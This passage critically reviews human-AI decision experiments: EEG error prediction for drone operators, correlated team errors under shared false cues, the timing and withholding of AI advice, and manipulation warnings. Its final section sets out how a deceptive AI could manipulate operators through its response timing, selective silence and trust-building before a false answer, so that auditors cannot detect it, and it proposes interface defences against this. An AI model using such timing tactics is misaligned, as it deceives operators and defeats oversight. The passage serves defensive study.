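The group's September 2026 study used a more cautious method. Baker and colleagues trained a classifier on 22 people and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each person. The EEG segment started 0.3 seconds after the reticle appeared and ended 0.1 seconds before the button press, which reduces the risk of detecting the movement itself. This classifier predicted whether the operator's answer would be right, rather than what the object was, so its accuracy can't be compared with the earlier figures.

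In the dim scene, the classifier correctly predicted whether the operator was right on 61.4% of trials. The researchers compare this with 50%, but operators were right 77.55% of the time, so a classifier that always predicted a right answer would have scored higher. A fairer comparison is with random guesses that predict right answers as often as the classifier did, which would score about 57%.

The classifier correctly identified 64.8% of right answers and 46.3% of wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, it would flag about 10 of the 22 wrong ones and 27 of the 78 right ones. A flagged answer would be wrong about 28% of the time, compared with 22% for answers in general. That increase is too small to justify stopping an operator because of a single warning.

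Asking people how sure they were worked better than the EEG classifier. When simulated teams of 16 were almost evenly split, giving more weight to confident members produced the right decision 99.4% of the time, compared with 88.2% for the classifier. But the EEG signal is available before the operator answers, while a confidence rating comes afterwards, when it may be too late for a warning.

Response times were less dependable than either. Across all trials, faster answers were more accurate, but on the evenly split trials, right answers took longer than wrong ones (1.549 seconds compared with 1.466). This may be because people disagreed most about targets, which were harder to recognise. People who looked longer may have been more likely to find the detail that identified a target. A system that flagged slow answers as likely errors would tend to flag the right answers on these trials.

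This reversal fits the idea that hesitation can accompany a better decision. But the September study does not mention AI cues, so it can't show that hesitating over a false cue helps.

### Whether confidence collapsed

The value of confidence in the September study seems to contradict the 2025 paper by Baker and colleagues. They reported that operators given false cues no longer knew when they were right, which they called a "metacognitive collapse". The correlation between confidence and accuracy was only 0.158.

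That correlation is weak, but operators' confidence still distinguished right answers from wrong ones to some extent. They were right on about 31% of the false-cue trials where their confidence was very low and 58% of those where it was very high. If confidence was roughly normally distributed, a randomly chosen right answer would have had a higher confidence rating than a wrong one about 59% of the time, compared with 50% if confidence were unrelated to accuracy. Operators were clearly overconfident, since they were wrong on about 42% of the answers they felt surest about.

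We can't call this a collapse without also knowing how well confidence tracked accuracy when the cues were correct, and the 2025 analysis covers only false cues. The September study doesn't provide that comparison because it doesn't separate trials by what an AI had advised. Confidence could track accuracy well across all trials but poorly when the AI is wrong.

False cues could weaken the relationship even if operators judged their own perception as well as ever. In the self-diagnosis experiment, agreement from the AI raised people's confidence, while contradiction barely changed it. Suppose a drone operator with no cue rates her confidence at 70 when she is right and 60 when she is wrong, and that a cue that agrees with her adds 8 points:

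| | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cue | 70 | 60 | 10 |
| Correct cue | 78 | 60 | 18 |
| False cue | 70 | 68 | 2 |

A false cue matches her answer only when she is wrong, so it makes her almost as confident in her wrong answers as in her right ones. With correct cues, her confidence is a better guide to whether she is right than it would be without an AI. If most cues are correct, confidence will look reliable overall, as it did in September, but it will still be a poor guide when the AI is wrong.

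## When a whole team sees the same false cue

If eight drone operators judge the same dim shape and the majority decides, one person's mistake usually doesn't change the result. This protection weakens when all eight have seen the same false red marker.

### Why votes usually beat individuals

The Marquis de Condorcet set out the mathematics of majority voting in 1785. Suppose each person is right 70% of the time and their errors are unrelated. A majority of three is then right 78% of the time, a majority of five 84%, and a majority of nine 90%. If each person is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers accuracy, and a majority of nine is right 27% of the time. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), voting works only when individuals do better than chance and their errors are not highly correlated.

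Keeping voters apart does not guarantee the second condition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never communicate can still err together because they share evidence, training or a noisy room. An AI cue that they all see is another shared cause of error.

A standard formula converts N voters with correlated errors into an effective number of independent ones:

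effective votes = N / (1 + (N − 1)r)

Here r is the average correlation between two people's errors. It is 0 when the errors are unrelated and 1 when everyone fails on the same cases. Eight people with r = 0.3 count as 8 / 3.1, or about 2.6, independent people. Recruiting more people hardly helps, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/r, or about 3.3.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied this formula to nine language models that judged how pairs of sentences were logically related. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Their majority vote was right on 72.0% of the questions, while the best single model was right on 71.8%. If the models had erred independently, the majority would have been right on about 94%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, compared with less than one expected if their errors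 were independent.

### What sharing a cue costs

We can use the drone experiment's figures for individuals to estimate how much a shared false cue could lower a team's accuracy. With the fast AI, operators were right 87.1% of the time when the cue was correct and 50.2% when it was false, or about 79% overall. To extend these figures to teams, we assume that operators err independently once we know whether the cue is correct, and that a coin toss settles ties.

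If eight operators each had a separate AI with independent errors, their majority would be right about 96% of the time. If they shared one AI, the majority would be right 99% of the time when the AI's cue was correct and 50% when it was false, or 89% overall. Individual operators are equally accurate in both cases, but the team loses seven percentage points with a shared AI because a false cue misleads everyone at once.

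Under the same assumption, sharing the fast AI creates an error correlation of 0.14 across all trials, so eight operators count as about four independent ones. The slow AI is wrong less often and misleads people less, so the correlation is 0.07 and eight operators count as 5.4.

On the false-cue trials alone, everyone has received the same false cue, so it no longer explains why one operator fails and another doesn't. Their errors could be independent on these trials and the vote could still fail, because each person is right only half the time. According to the encyclopedia entry, this is a general tension, because taking common causes into account makes independence more plausible but also singles out misleading cases in which people are no longer better than chance.

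A shared AI doesn't always make people's errors more alike. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 576 medical novices learned to diagnose lung cancer from CT scans. In the second, novices who had used an AI during earlier cases made fewer of the same errors when they later worked without it. The drone operators, by contrast, all saw the same cue as they decided.

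### The simulated teams

Baker and colleagues did not put any operators in teams. They took the recorded answers of 17 people who had worked alone, formed every possible team of two, four, six and eight, and calculated what each would have decided. They did the same in their 2025 paper, which used only an instant AI. These are the results for false cues in the dim scene:

| | Average individual | Team without EEG | Team with EEG |
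|---|---|---|---|
| 2026, fast AI, eight people | 50.2% | 74.15% | 81.77% |
| 2026, slow AI, four people | 61.1% | 85.85% | 92.79% |
| 2026, slow AI, eight people | 61.1% | 100.0% | not reported |
| 2025, instant AI, eight people | 43.5% | 42.65% | 68.34% |

The 2025 team without EEG decided by a plain majority vote, while the 2026 teams gave quicker answers more weight. The 2025 team with EEG used only the classifiers' predictions, while the 2026 teams gave equal weight to those predictions and the operators' own answers.

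According to Baker and colleagues' explanation of the 2026 results, the fast AI made everyone comply at once, so their errors were highly correlated and a larger team could not cancel them out. The slow AI led to less correlated errors, which did cancel out.

### Checking the explanation

If correlation explains the difference, the fast team should do worse than independent voters would, and the slow team should do no better. Neither is true:

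| | Independent voters | Best possible plain majority | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast AI, eight people | 50% | 67% | 74.15% |
| Slow AI, four people | 66% | 70% | 85.85% |
| Slow AI, eight people | 73% | 81% | 100.0% |

The first column assumes that everyone is equally accurate and errs independently. A team of eight such people, each 50.2% accurate, would get about half the false-cue objects right, so correlated errors aren't needed to explain why the fast team fell short of 100%. Correlation would make little difference here anyway, because a team whose members each have a 50% chance of being right scores about 50% whether they err independently or on the same objects.

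The second column allows any pattern of errors and any differences between operators, provided their average accuracy matches the reported one. For teams of eight, the best pattern has 12 of the 17 operators right on some objects and nobody right on the others. Even then, a plain majority vote falls well short of the reported team figures, so something other than errors cancelling out must have helped both teams.

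The 2025 collapse is easier to explain. Individuals were right less than half the time, so adding voters should make the team worse. How much worse depends on which of two published figures is correct. Baker and colleagues report 43.5% accuracy for individuals and 46.53% for pairs, but these should be equal, because a two-person vote with random tie-breaking is as accurate as its average member. If the figure for pairs is correct, eight independent voters would be right 42.5% of the time, almost exactly the reported 42.65%. If the figure for individuals is correct, they would be right only 36% of the time, and the higher reported result would suggest some correlation between voters.

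The researchers could measure the correlation by publishing how many of the 17 operators were right on each false-cue object. If errors were independent at 50.2%, these counts would cluster around 8.5, with a standard deviation of about 2. If the correlation were 0.3, the standard deviation would be about 5, and on many objects nearly all the operators would be right or nearly all would be wrong.

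### Weighting by speed

The 2026 teams may have beaten a plain majority because of how they weighted the votes. In the 2025 paper, Baker and colleagues scaled all response times from 0 to 1 and subtracted each one from 1, so the quickest answer got a weight of 1 and the slowest got 0. The 2026 weights were probably calculated the same way.

With the slow AI, this rule favours people who never saw the false cue. Suppose response times range from 0.5 to 2.5 seconds, and a false cue appears after 1.2 seconds. Three operators answer correctly at 0.8 seconds, and each gets a weight of 0.85. The other five wait for the cue, follow it at 2 seconds, and each get a weight of 0.25. A plain majority vote would be wrong by five to three, but the weighted vote is right by 2.55 to 1.25. The team appears to recover, although nobody in it has experienced or resolved any conflict.

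The fast team's result is harder to explain by blind compliance. If an instant false cue triggers a reflex, the wrong answers should be the quick ones, and weighting answers by speed should hurt the team. Linn, Lawley and colleagues (2024), in *Fast decisions reflect biases, slow decisions do not*, derived a similar prediction from the accumulation model. In a large group of independent deciders with different initial biases, the first to answer follow their bias regardless of the truth, while the last to answer decide as if they had no initial bias.

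But the fast team scored 74.15%, above the 67% limit for a plain majority. If the individual and team figures come from the same answers, the weighting must have helped, so correct answers to false cues tended to be quicker than wrong ones. If people were following the cues by reflex, the wrong answers should have been quicker.

Differences between operators could explain this. In the 2025 experiment, the best member of each eight-person team averaged 82.6% correct on false-cue trials, compared with 43.5% for the average individual. With about 24 false cues per person, luck alone would raise the best of eight to only about 58%, so some people must have been much harder to mislead. If those people also tended to answer quickly, weighting answers by speed would give the most reliable operators more influence.

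Late answers are another possible explanation, because an operator who misses the deadline may count as wrong in the individual average but cast no vote in the team. If this happened on roughly one in five of the fast AI's false cues, the remaining answers would be accurate enough for independent voters to reach about 74%. That would be a lot of missed deadlines, but the published figures do not rule it out.

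Baker and colleagues found in their September study that weighting answers by speed did worse as teams grew. In that study, the correct answers were the slower ones when votes were evenly split. Weighting by speed might still work when a cue arrives late, but a team would need to know beforehand whether the quick answers were the correct ones.

### A perfect score on about 15 objects

The slow AI's 100% accuracy for eight-person teams is puzzling even with speed weights. An eight-person team is two four-person teams, and its weighted total is the sum of theirs, so if both halves favour the wrong answer, the whole team must too. About 14% of four-person decisions were wrong. If the two halves failed independently, about 2% of eight-person decisions would be wrong for this reason alone. Some objects are harder than others, which would normally make the halves fail together more often. Either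 the errors fell in an unusual pattern in which the two halves did not fail together, or the two results come from different sets of trials.

A perfect score also leaves a team's true accuracy uncertain when the slow AI gave only about 15 false cues. If a team gets 15 out of 15 right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy extends down to 78%.

### Why 11.7 million decisions are not 11.7 million observations

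Baker and colleagues simulated more than 11.7 million team decisions by reusing about 5,100 individual answers, and they say this number of decisions gives "a high degree of statistical confidence". The 17 operators can form 39,202 different teams of two, four, six or eight, and each team decides on about 300 trials. Each operator belongs to 11,440 of the 24,310 eight-person teams, so a single wrong answer is counted in 11,440 eight-person decisions.

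Forming more teams therefore gives a more precise description of these 17 people and these objects, but it adds no information about other people or objects. Similarly, copying every row of a spreadsheet 100 times would make a standard test statistic about ten times larger. The 2025 paper reports a *t* statistic of 244.70 for the advantage of EEG over a majority vote, and much of its size comes from this repetition.

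Baker and colleagues defend their paired tests on the grounds that they compare the voting methods on the same teams and trials. Pairing removes differences between teams from the comparison, but it doesn't make overlapping teams independent.

The number of objects gives a better sense of the evidence. Adding EEG improved the fast eight-person team by 7.62 points, or two to three of about 33 false-cue objects. It improved the slow four-person team by 6.94 points, or about one object in 15. The paper reports p < 0.0001 for both. If EEG had instead corrected three of the 33 objects for every team and caused no new errors, the gain would be nine points, but a simple test that counts each object once would give p = 0.25.

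*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured this kind of mistake using ten language models that judged pairs of answers. The researchers found a significant result in 79% of samples of 100 pairs when they treated every vote as independent, but in only 52% when they treated each pair as one observation. The drone teams have a further problem, because each person's answers appear in thousands of teams.

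A fairer analysis would repeatedly draw new sets of operators and objects from the data, rebuild the teams each time, and measure how much the difference between methods varied. It would still be limited by having only 15 slow false cues.

### What EEG adds when nobody knows the cue is false

The results for false cues alone also exaggerate how useful EEG would be, because a real team doesn't know which cues are false. Across all the dim-scene trials in 2025, eight-person teams that used only EEG were right 91.37% of the time, compared with 89.35% for a plain majority vote. Weighting votes by the operators' own confidence, which requires no electrode cap, gave 91.07%. For pairs, EEG alone did worse than the plain vote, at 81.23% against 84.53%.

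The advantage is so much smaller because ignoring the operators' answers also loses the benefit of correct cues. The published figures imply that the EEG-only team was right on about 96% of trials with correct cues, compared with 99% for the majority. Individuals face the same trade-off between overreliance and under-reliance.

Combining EEG and confidence did better overall, at 93.33%. When the cues were false, however, the combination fell to 63.16%, below the 68.34% for EEG alone, so the best method depends on how often the AI is wrong.

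The 2025 EEG figures may also be too high. Baker and colleagues say they applied each person's finished classifier to all of that person's valid trials, which would include the trials it was trained on. The 2026 analysis avoided this.

### What a live team study would have to record

Baker and colleagues argue that their simulation resembles remote operations in which people contribute without meeting. The comparison is reasonable for a system that collects private answers and counts them, but the simulation doesn't show what happens when operators know they have teammates or can see each other's answers.

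Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to follow an automated system's wrong directives when other information contradicted the directives. Training about automation bias reduced these errors.

People may also put in less effort when they know someone else is checking. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in a simulated chemical plant, where pairs checked so much less that together they covered no more of the automated decisions than one person alone. In Cymek's own experiments, people searched images for rare targets, as in mammography. Second inspectors searched for less time when they could see the first inspector's marks, but showed no sign of reduced effort when the marks were hidden. Both kinds of pair still found more targets than people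 working alone.

If operators can see each other's answers, the quickest can influence the rest. *Hitting probabilities for fast stochastic search* (2024) cites modelling work in which many quick deciders could sway a group towards the same hasty choice, while a few could make the others more careful. An instant false cue might lead many operators to give the same wrong answer quickly. A slower operator could then mistake their agreement for independent support for the AI's marker, when they had copied the error from it.

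To detect this, a live study would have to record each operator's private answer before showing her anyone else's, then log when each teammate's answer became visible and whether she changed her mind. It would also have to record the exact time of every cue, count late answers separately, and measure effort, for example by how long each person looked at the object. Teams without an AI would provide the baseline.

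The most informative comparison would change only whether the errors are shared. In half of the teams, every member would see the same false cues. In the rest, each member would see the same number of false cues, but on different objects. If correlated errors are the problem, the teams with different false cues should make better decisions even though their members are no more accurate alone. Running both versions with instant and delayed cues would show whether delay makes errors less correlated, as Baker and colleagues propose, or only makes individuals more accurate. The analysis would have to treat each team as one unit, so 120 people in teams of four would provide 30 observations.

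## Choosing when advice appears

Voting gives little protection against a false cue that the whole team has seen, so a designer has to consider when to show the cue, or whether to show it at all. The answer depends on how often the AI is right about that kind of case, because a delay that helps people reject wrong advice may also lead them to reject correct advice.

### When a delay pays

Suppose a delay cuts acceptance of wrong advice from 50% to 40% and acceptance of right advice from 90% to 86%, where accepting means giving the same final answer as the AI. Suppose also that the only possible answers are "target" and "harmless". An operator who rejects wrong advice is then always right, and one who rejects right advice is always wrong. If the AI is right with probability r:

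accuracy with instant advice = 0.90r + 0.50(1 − r)

accuracy with delayed advice = 0.86r + 0.60(1 − r)

| AI is right | Instant advice | Delayed advice | Effect of the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 74.0% | 75.6% | +1.6 points |
| 78% | 81.2% | 80.3% | −0.9 points |
| 90% | 86.0% | 83.4% | −2.6 points |

The delay prevents a fifth of the overreliance, but it lowers accuracy with both AIs in the drone experiment, which are right 78% and 90% of the time. For every 100 recommendations from the 90% AI, the delay leads operators to reject one more of the ten wrong ones, but also 3.6 more of the 90 right ones. The delay improves accuracy only if the AI is right less than 71% of the time.

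Delaying the advice is harder to justify when there are more than two possible answers, because someone who rejects a wrong suggestion can still choose another wrong answer. In the meal experiment, people who rejected a wrong suggestion under the forcing designs picked the right ingredient about half the time. At that rate, the delay would help only if the AI were right less than 56% of the time.

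These figures are based on treating all errors as equally bad. If following wrong advice does more harm than rejecting right advice, delaying the advice can be worthwhile with a better AI. Following wrong advice has to be about 1.4 times as harmful when the AI is right 78% of the time, and 3.6 times when it is right 90% of the time. Firing on a farm vehicle could easily be that much worse than letting a target go. But only some wrong advice leads the operator to fire on a farm vehicle, because a false blue marker leads them to spare a real target.

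Delaying only the red markers would fail if the blue ones still appeared immediately, because operators would soon learn that a reticle without a colour was about to turn red.

An AI's reliability also varies between cases. Software that is right 90% of the time overall might be right about only 65% of dim, distant shapes. If the designer can identify those cases in advance, delaying the advice would help, but showing none might help more. People in the September drone study were right about 77.5% of the time in the dim scene. An operator who is that accurate alone does best with no advice when the AI is right on less than about 67% of cases, and with instant advice when it is right on more than 71%. Delay is best only between those limits, and by less than half a percentage point. The exact limits depend on the made-up acceptance rates, which probably also change with reliability, but a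 designer who knows where the AI is weak should consider leaving out its advice there.

### A system that learns when to stay silent

In *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, Noti and Chen (2022) tested this idea by asking participants to estimate the risk that a criminal defendant released before trial would commit another crime or fail to appear in court.

The system had two parts, a risk model trained on 47,141 past defendants and an advising policy. The policy used the defendant's description, the model's estimate and the participant's first estimate to predict whether the model's estimate was closer to the truth than the participant's. If so, the participant saw the model's estimate and could revise their own. Otherwise the participant saw no advice and the first estimate stood. Noti and Chen trained the policy on 6,250 estimates that 250 people had made in an earlier experiment.

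They then recruited 1,096 people on Mechanical Turk and split them into five groups. Each person judged 50 defendants. The score below is 1 minus the distance between the final estimate and what happened. For example, an estimate of 30% for a defendant who kept to the terms of release scores 0.7.

| When participants saw the model's estimate | Average score | Adopted it exactly when it differed from theirs |
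|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.560 | – |
| Always | 0.578 | 30.5% |
| On randomly chosen cases | 0.578 | 68.3% |
| When the policy expected it to help | 0.622 | 73.5% |
| Only when it really was more accurate | 0.653 | 72.3% |

The policy showed advice on 37% of cases and was right about whether to show or withhold it 74% of the time. Withholding advice at random did not beat always showing it, so the benefit came from choosing the cases well. On a second score, which penalises large errors more heavily, the policy's lead over constant advice was smaller (0.781 against 0.770), and the model alone scored higher than both groups, at about 0.80.

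Withholding advice protected people less than the drop in bad advice would suggest. In the group that always saw advice, 58 of every 100 model estimates were no more accurate than the participant's own. Under the policy, the published averages imply that people saw only about 13 such estimates per 100 defendants. But they were much more likely to adopt the advice they saw than people who always received it. If people adopted unhelpful advice as often as helpful advice, they would have adopted about 9 unhelpful estimates per 100 defendants under the policy and 18 with constant advice. (Both figures are somewhat too high, because some unhelpful estimates matched the participant's own.) Noti and Chen found a similar but modest correlation within the random group, where people who happened to receive less advice followed a larger share of it. They call this the "scarcity effect".

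The policy also reduced one kind of error but increased another. If an estimate above 30% counts as "high risk", people using the policy wrongly labeled 23% of the defendants who kept to their terms as high risk, compared with 38% for people who always saw advice. But they missed 51% of the defendants who broke their terms, compared with 42% for people who always saw advice. A court that worried most about missed offenders might prefer constant advice despite its lower average score.

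Constant advice also changed the estimates people made before seeing it. The model never gave a risk of zero, and people who always saw its estimates almost stopped doing so too. People without advice gave zero in 10.5% of their estimates, and were more accurate than usual when they did.

### What later work has added

The advising policy predicts whether the model is more accurate than the person, but not whether the person will make good use of the advice. Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues (2026), in *Should I stay or should I show?*, estimate the effect on the final decision directly:

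value of showing advice = chance of error without it − chance of error with it

They estimate both chances from cases that some people judged with advice and others without. If the system can show advice on only a share of cases, the best rule is to show it where its value is highest and never where its value is negative. The rule doesn't depend on the operator's first answer, so it could also control instant advice.

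Showing advice where it is expected to help can differ sharply from showing it on hard cases. In data on fraudulent emails, people were right about 79% of the time alone and 76% with AI advice on every email. In a simulation, showing advice only where it was expected to help, on up to 30% of the emails, raised accuracy to about 81%. Choosing emails by a classifier's uncertainty never did better than showing no advice, because advice does not necessarily help on hard emails.

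Giacchetta and colleagues compared the rule with people's own choices of when to ask, in two studies with a total of 545 participants. On noisy images, people were right 80% of the time when the rule determined the timing and 77% when they chose it themselves. On emails, there was no clear difference (82% with the rule and 83% with their own choices). People followed 96% of the email advice they had asked for, but only 85% of the advice that appeared without their asking. The researchers suggest that people value information more when they have chosen it. But people who ask are probably already unsure, which would also make them more likely to follow wrong advice.

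Withholding AI advice on some decisions can change how people treat the advice they do receive. In *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026) gave 455 people eight financial decisions. One group received AI advice on all eight. The other received none on two of the first six but did receive it on the last two, and the instructions explained that the AI gave advice when it judged its input to be beneficial.

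The 30% of participants who rated their own financial skill highest switched to the AI's choice after 53.3% of these last recommendations if the AI had sometimes given no advice, compared with 38.2% if it had always given advice. For the other participants, the rates were 68.1% with the selective AI and 73.4% with the AI that always gave advice, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers argue that withholding some advice spared confident people the effort of repeatedly comparing the AI's view with their own.

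The control group suggests another explanation. Each decision had two good options, and on two of the early decisions, the AI that always spoke could recommend one of them to a participant who had picked the other. Confident people may have tired of being contradicted for no reason. All the advice was correct, so the experiment measured receptiveness to advice but not overreliance. If the AI's silence makes confident people more receptive in general, they may accept more wrong advice too.

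Advice that is always available can also remove useful doubt. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), access to AI advice cut the share of "I don't know" answers from 35% to 1%. When people could earn money for accuracy, the share fell from 39% to 7%. A baggage screener who would have admitted doubt and opened a suitcase might instead follow the software's mark. Designers should therefore count lost requests for help as a drawback of showing advice on every case.

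### Pointing to the moment without giving the answer

An AI can also flag a decision as important without recommending a choice. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Action vs. Attention Signals for Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, 36 of whom held master titles. The players completed full games. In some games, the AI showed them the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only flagged such moments as important. The remaining games had no AI help.

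Players who saw the best move did better on that move than players who saw only a flag saying that the move was important. But the first group made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the moves that followed, without further help. Players who saw only the flag thought more carefully at the critical moment and played better afterwards. Both kinds of help were better than none. Strong players got more than 70% of the benefit of seeing the best move from the flag alone, while weaker players got less.

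The researchers call the later decline the "uncharted waters" effect, and think that being given the move interrupted players' thinking and reduced their effort. One participant quoted in INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* admitted to getting lazy and trusting the revealed moves "without calculating". But a revealed move can also take a player into a position she would never have chosen and doesn't understand, which would cause mistakes even if she thought just as hard. The researchers could separate these explanations by looking at moments where players with only a flag found the same best move themselves. Both groups would then continue from the same position, so any remaining difference would come from how they reached it.

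A second chess project suggests that the right moments to intervene depend on the player. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) found that when the opponent's king was exposed, its method tended to intervene for weaker players but not for stronger ones. The paper's proposed explanation is that weaker players may need help to finish such an attack, while stronger players already know how.

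The chess AI's moves were highly accurate, so Poulidis and colleagues did not test what happens when the advice is wrong. A mistaken flag should do less damage than a wrong answer. If baggage software outlines part of a suitcase without calling it a threat, a mistaken outline wastes some of the screener's time, but she still identifies the object herself. It could also draw her eye away from a real weapon elsewhere in the case. People also need time to use a flag, and a drone operator with 2.5 seconds may not have enough.

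### Warnings at the moment of choice

Designers can also choose when to warn people that an AI may be manipulating them. In *AI Watchdog* (August 2026), Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had 150 people plan a trip and prepare a work presentation with a chatbot. At ten scripted points, the chatbot used a manipulative tactic, such as flattery or a one-sided description of a hotel, and participants then made a choice.

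A separate program monitored the conversation, represented on screen by an animated dog. The researchers assigned 30 people to each of five conditions:

| Warning | Steered choices that followed the chatbot |
|---|---|
| None | 71.7% |
| Briefing beforehand | 60.0% |
| Briefing beforehand, plus writing an example | 59.3% |
| Warning when the program detected a tactic | 53.7% |
| The same warning, plus a compulsory written reply | 63.0% |

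Only the dismissible warning clearly reduced compliance. The reduction was 18 points, with a 95% confidence interval that would run from about 8 to 28 points. The results did not support the preregistered prediction that a warning requiring a reply would protect people best, or the prediction that extra effort would strengthen both the briefings and the warnings.

The two versions of the warning differed by 9.3 points, but with 30 people in each, the interval for that difference runs from about −1 to 20, so the experiment doesn't show that making people stop and write weakened the warning. It also doesn't show that warnings work better at the moment of choice than beforehand, because the 6-point gap between the dismissable warning and the plain briefing could be chance too.

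The clearest example of harm was a choice between two real hotels, where the chatbot favoured the one with the lower rating and higher price. Half of the people without a warning chose it, compared with 13% of those who could dismiss the warning. Some of the other steered suggestions may have been reasonable, since a museum suggested with a compliment can still be a good one. No group received the same suggestions without manipulation, so we can't tell how much of the 71.7% the tactics caused.

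The compliance rate also leaves out the ordinary choices between the steered ones, so it doesn't measure whether warnings made people reject good suggestions. This is a concern because, in the dismissable-warning condition, the program raised about four alerts per person where the script contained no tactic, and about nine where it did. If roughly one alert in three is false, an effective warning could cause a lot of under-reliance.

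People could resist the manipulation without reporting it. Participants were able to flag any message they found suspicious, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one, and the dismissable warning did not clearly change that. So asking operators whether they noticed anything wrong would be a poor way to judge whether a warning worked.

### An AI that chooses its own timing

A system that can predict when advice will improve a decision could also help find the cases where false advice would do the most damage. Noti and Chen say that someone could misuse such technology to push people towards decisions that are bad for them.

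Claims about how a deceptive AI would use timing are inferred from the mechanisms, not from experimental results. Poonsiriwong and colleagues, for example, fixed in advance the turns at which their chatbot manipulated people, so their study doesn't show what timing a deceptive AI would use.

When the operator can interpret the image herself, a deceptive AI would probably be most likely to mislead her by answering immediately, before she has formed her own judgement. A delay would give her time to find evidence against the false advice. It might also make the AI seem careful, but any trust gained that way would probably be too small to make up for the extra scrutiny.

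When the image is unreadable, the deceiver loses almost nothing by waiting, because the operator learns little by looking. It gains if she trusts it more for seeming thoughtful. The deceiver would therefore answer quickly on clear images and slowly on obscure ones. An honest AI that needed longer for difficult images would do the same, so an auditor couldn't tell the two apart from their response times.

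A deceptive AI could also teach operators to trust its slow answers by answering slowly and correctly for weeks before giving a slow false answer. Waiting until just before the deadline seems less likely to work, because hurried people tend to keep the answer they already have. It would mainly work on operators who wait for the AI's advice before forming a judgment.

Withholding advice may be the hardest tactic to detect. If software that normally marks threats doesn't mark one suitcase, there is no false statement for an investigator to find. Silence could also increase trust. Wolczynski and colleagues had their AI withhold advice at random, yet confident participants who had read that it gave advice only when useful accepted more of its later advice.

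One defence is to stop the AI from controlling when its advice appears. The interface could hold every answer and release it at a fixed moment, such as two seconds after the image appears or as soon as the operator records a judgement. The operator could then infer nothing from response time, including whether an honest AI had hesitated over a hard case. To stop the AI from choosing when to stay silent, the interface could require and log an answer on every case, while a separate program decided which answers to show. Noti and Chen separated their risk model from their advising policy partly so that the model would learn only to be accurate, and not to steer people with biased estimates. A deceptive AI could still choose which cases to lie about, but an auditor could use the log to check whether its errors fell mostly on images that operators couldn't read.

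An experiment could measure how much control over timing adds to a deceiver's influence. Two groups of screeners would see the same false marks on the same suitcases, with the same set of delays. For one group, software trained to get its false marks accepted would choose the delay for each suitcase. For the other, the experimenters would shuffle those delays among the suitcases. If the first group accepted more false marks, it would be because the software had matched its delays to the suitcases. A third group would see every mark at a fixed moment. Its results would show how much an interface could protect screeners by fixing the timing, and how many correct marks they would reject as a result.
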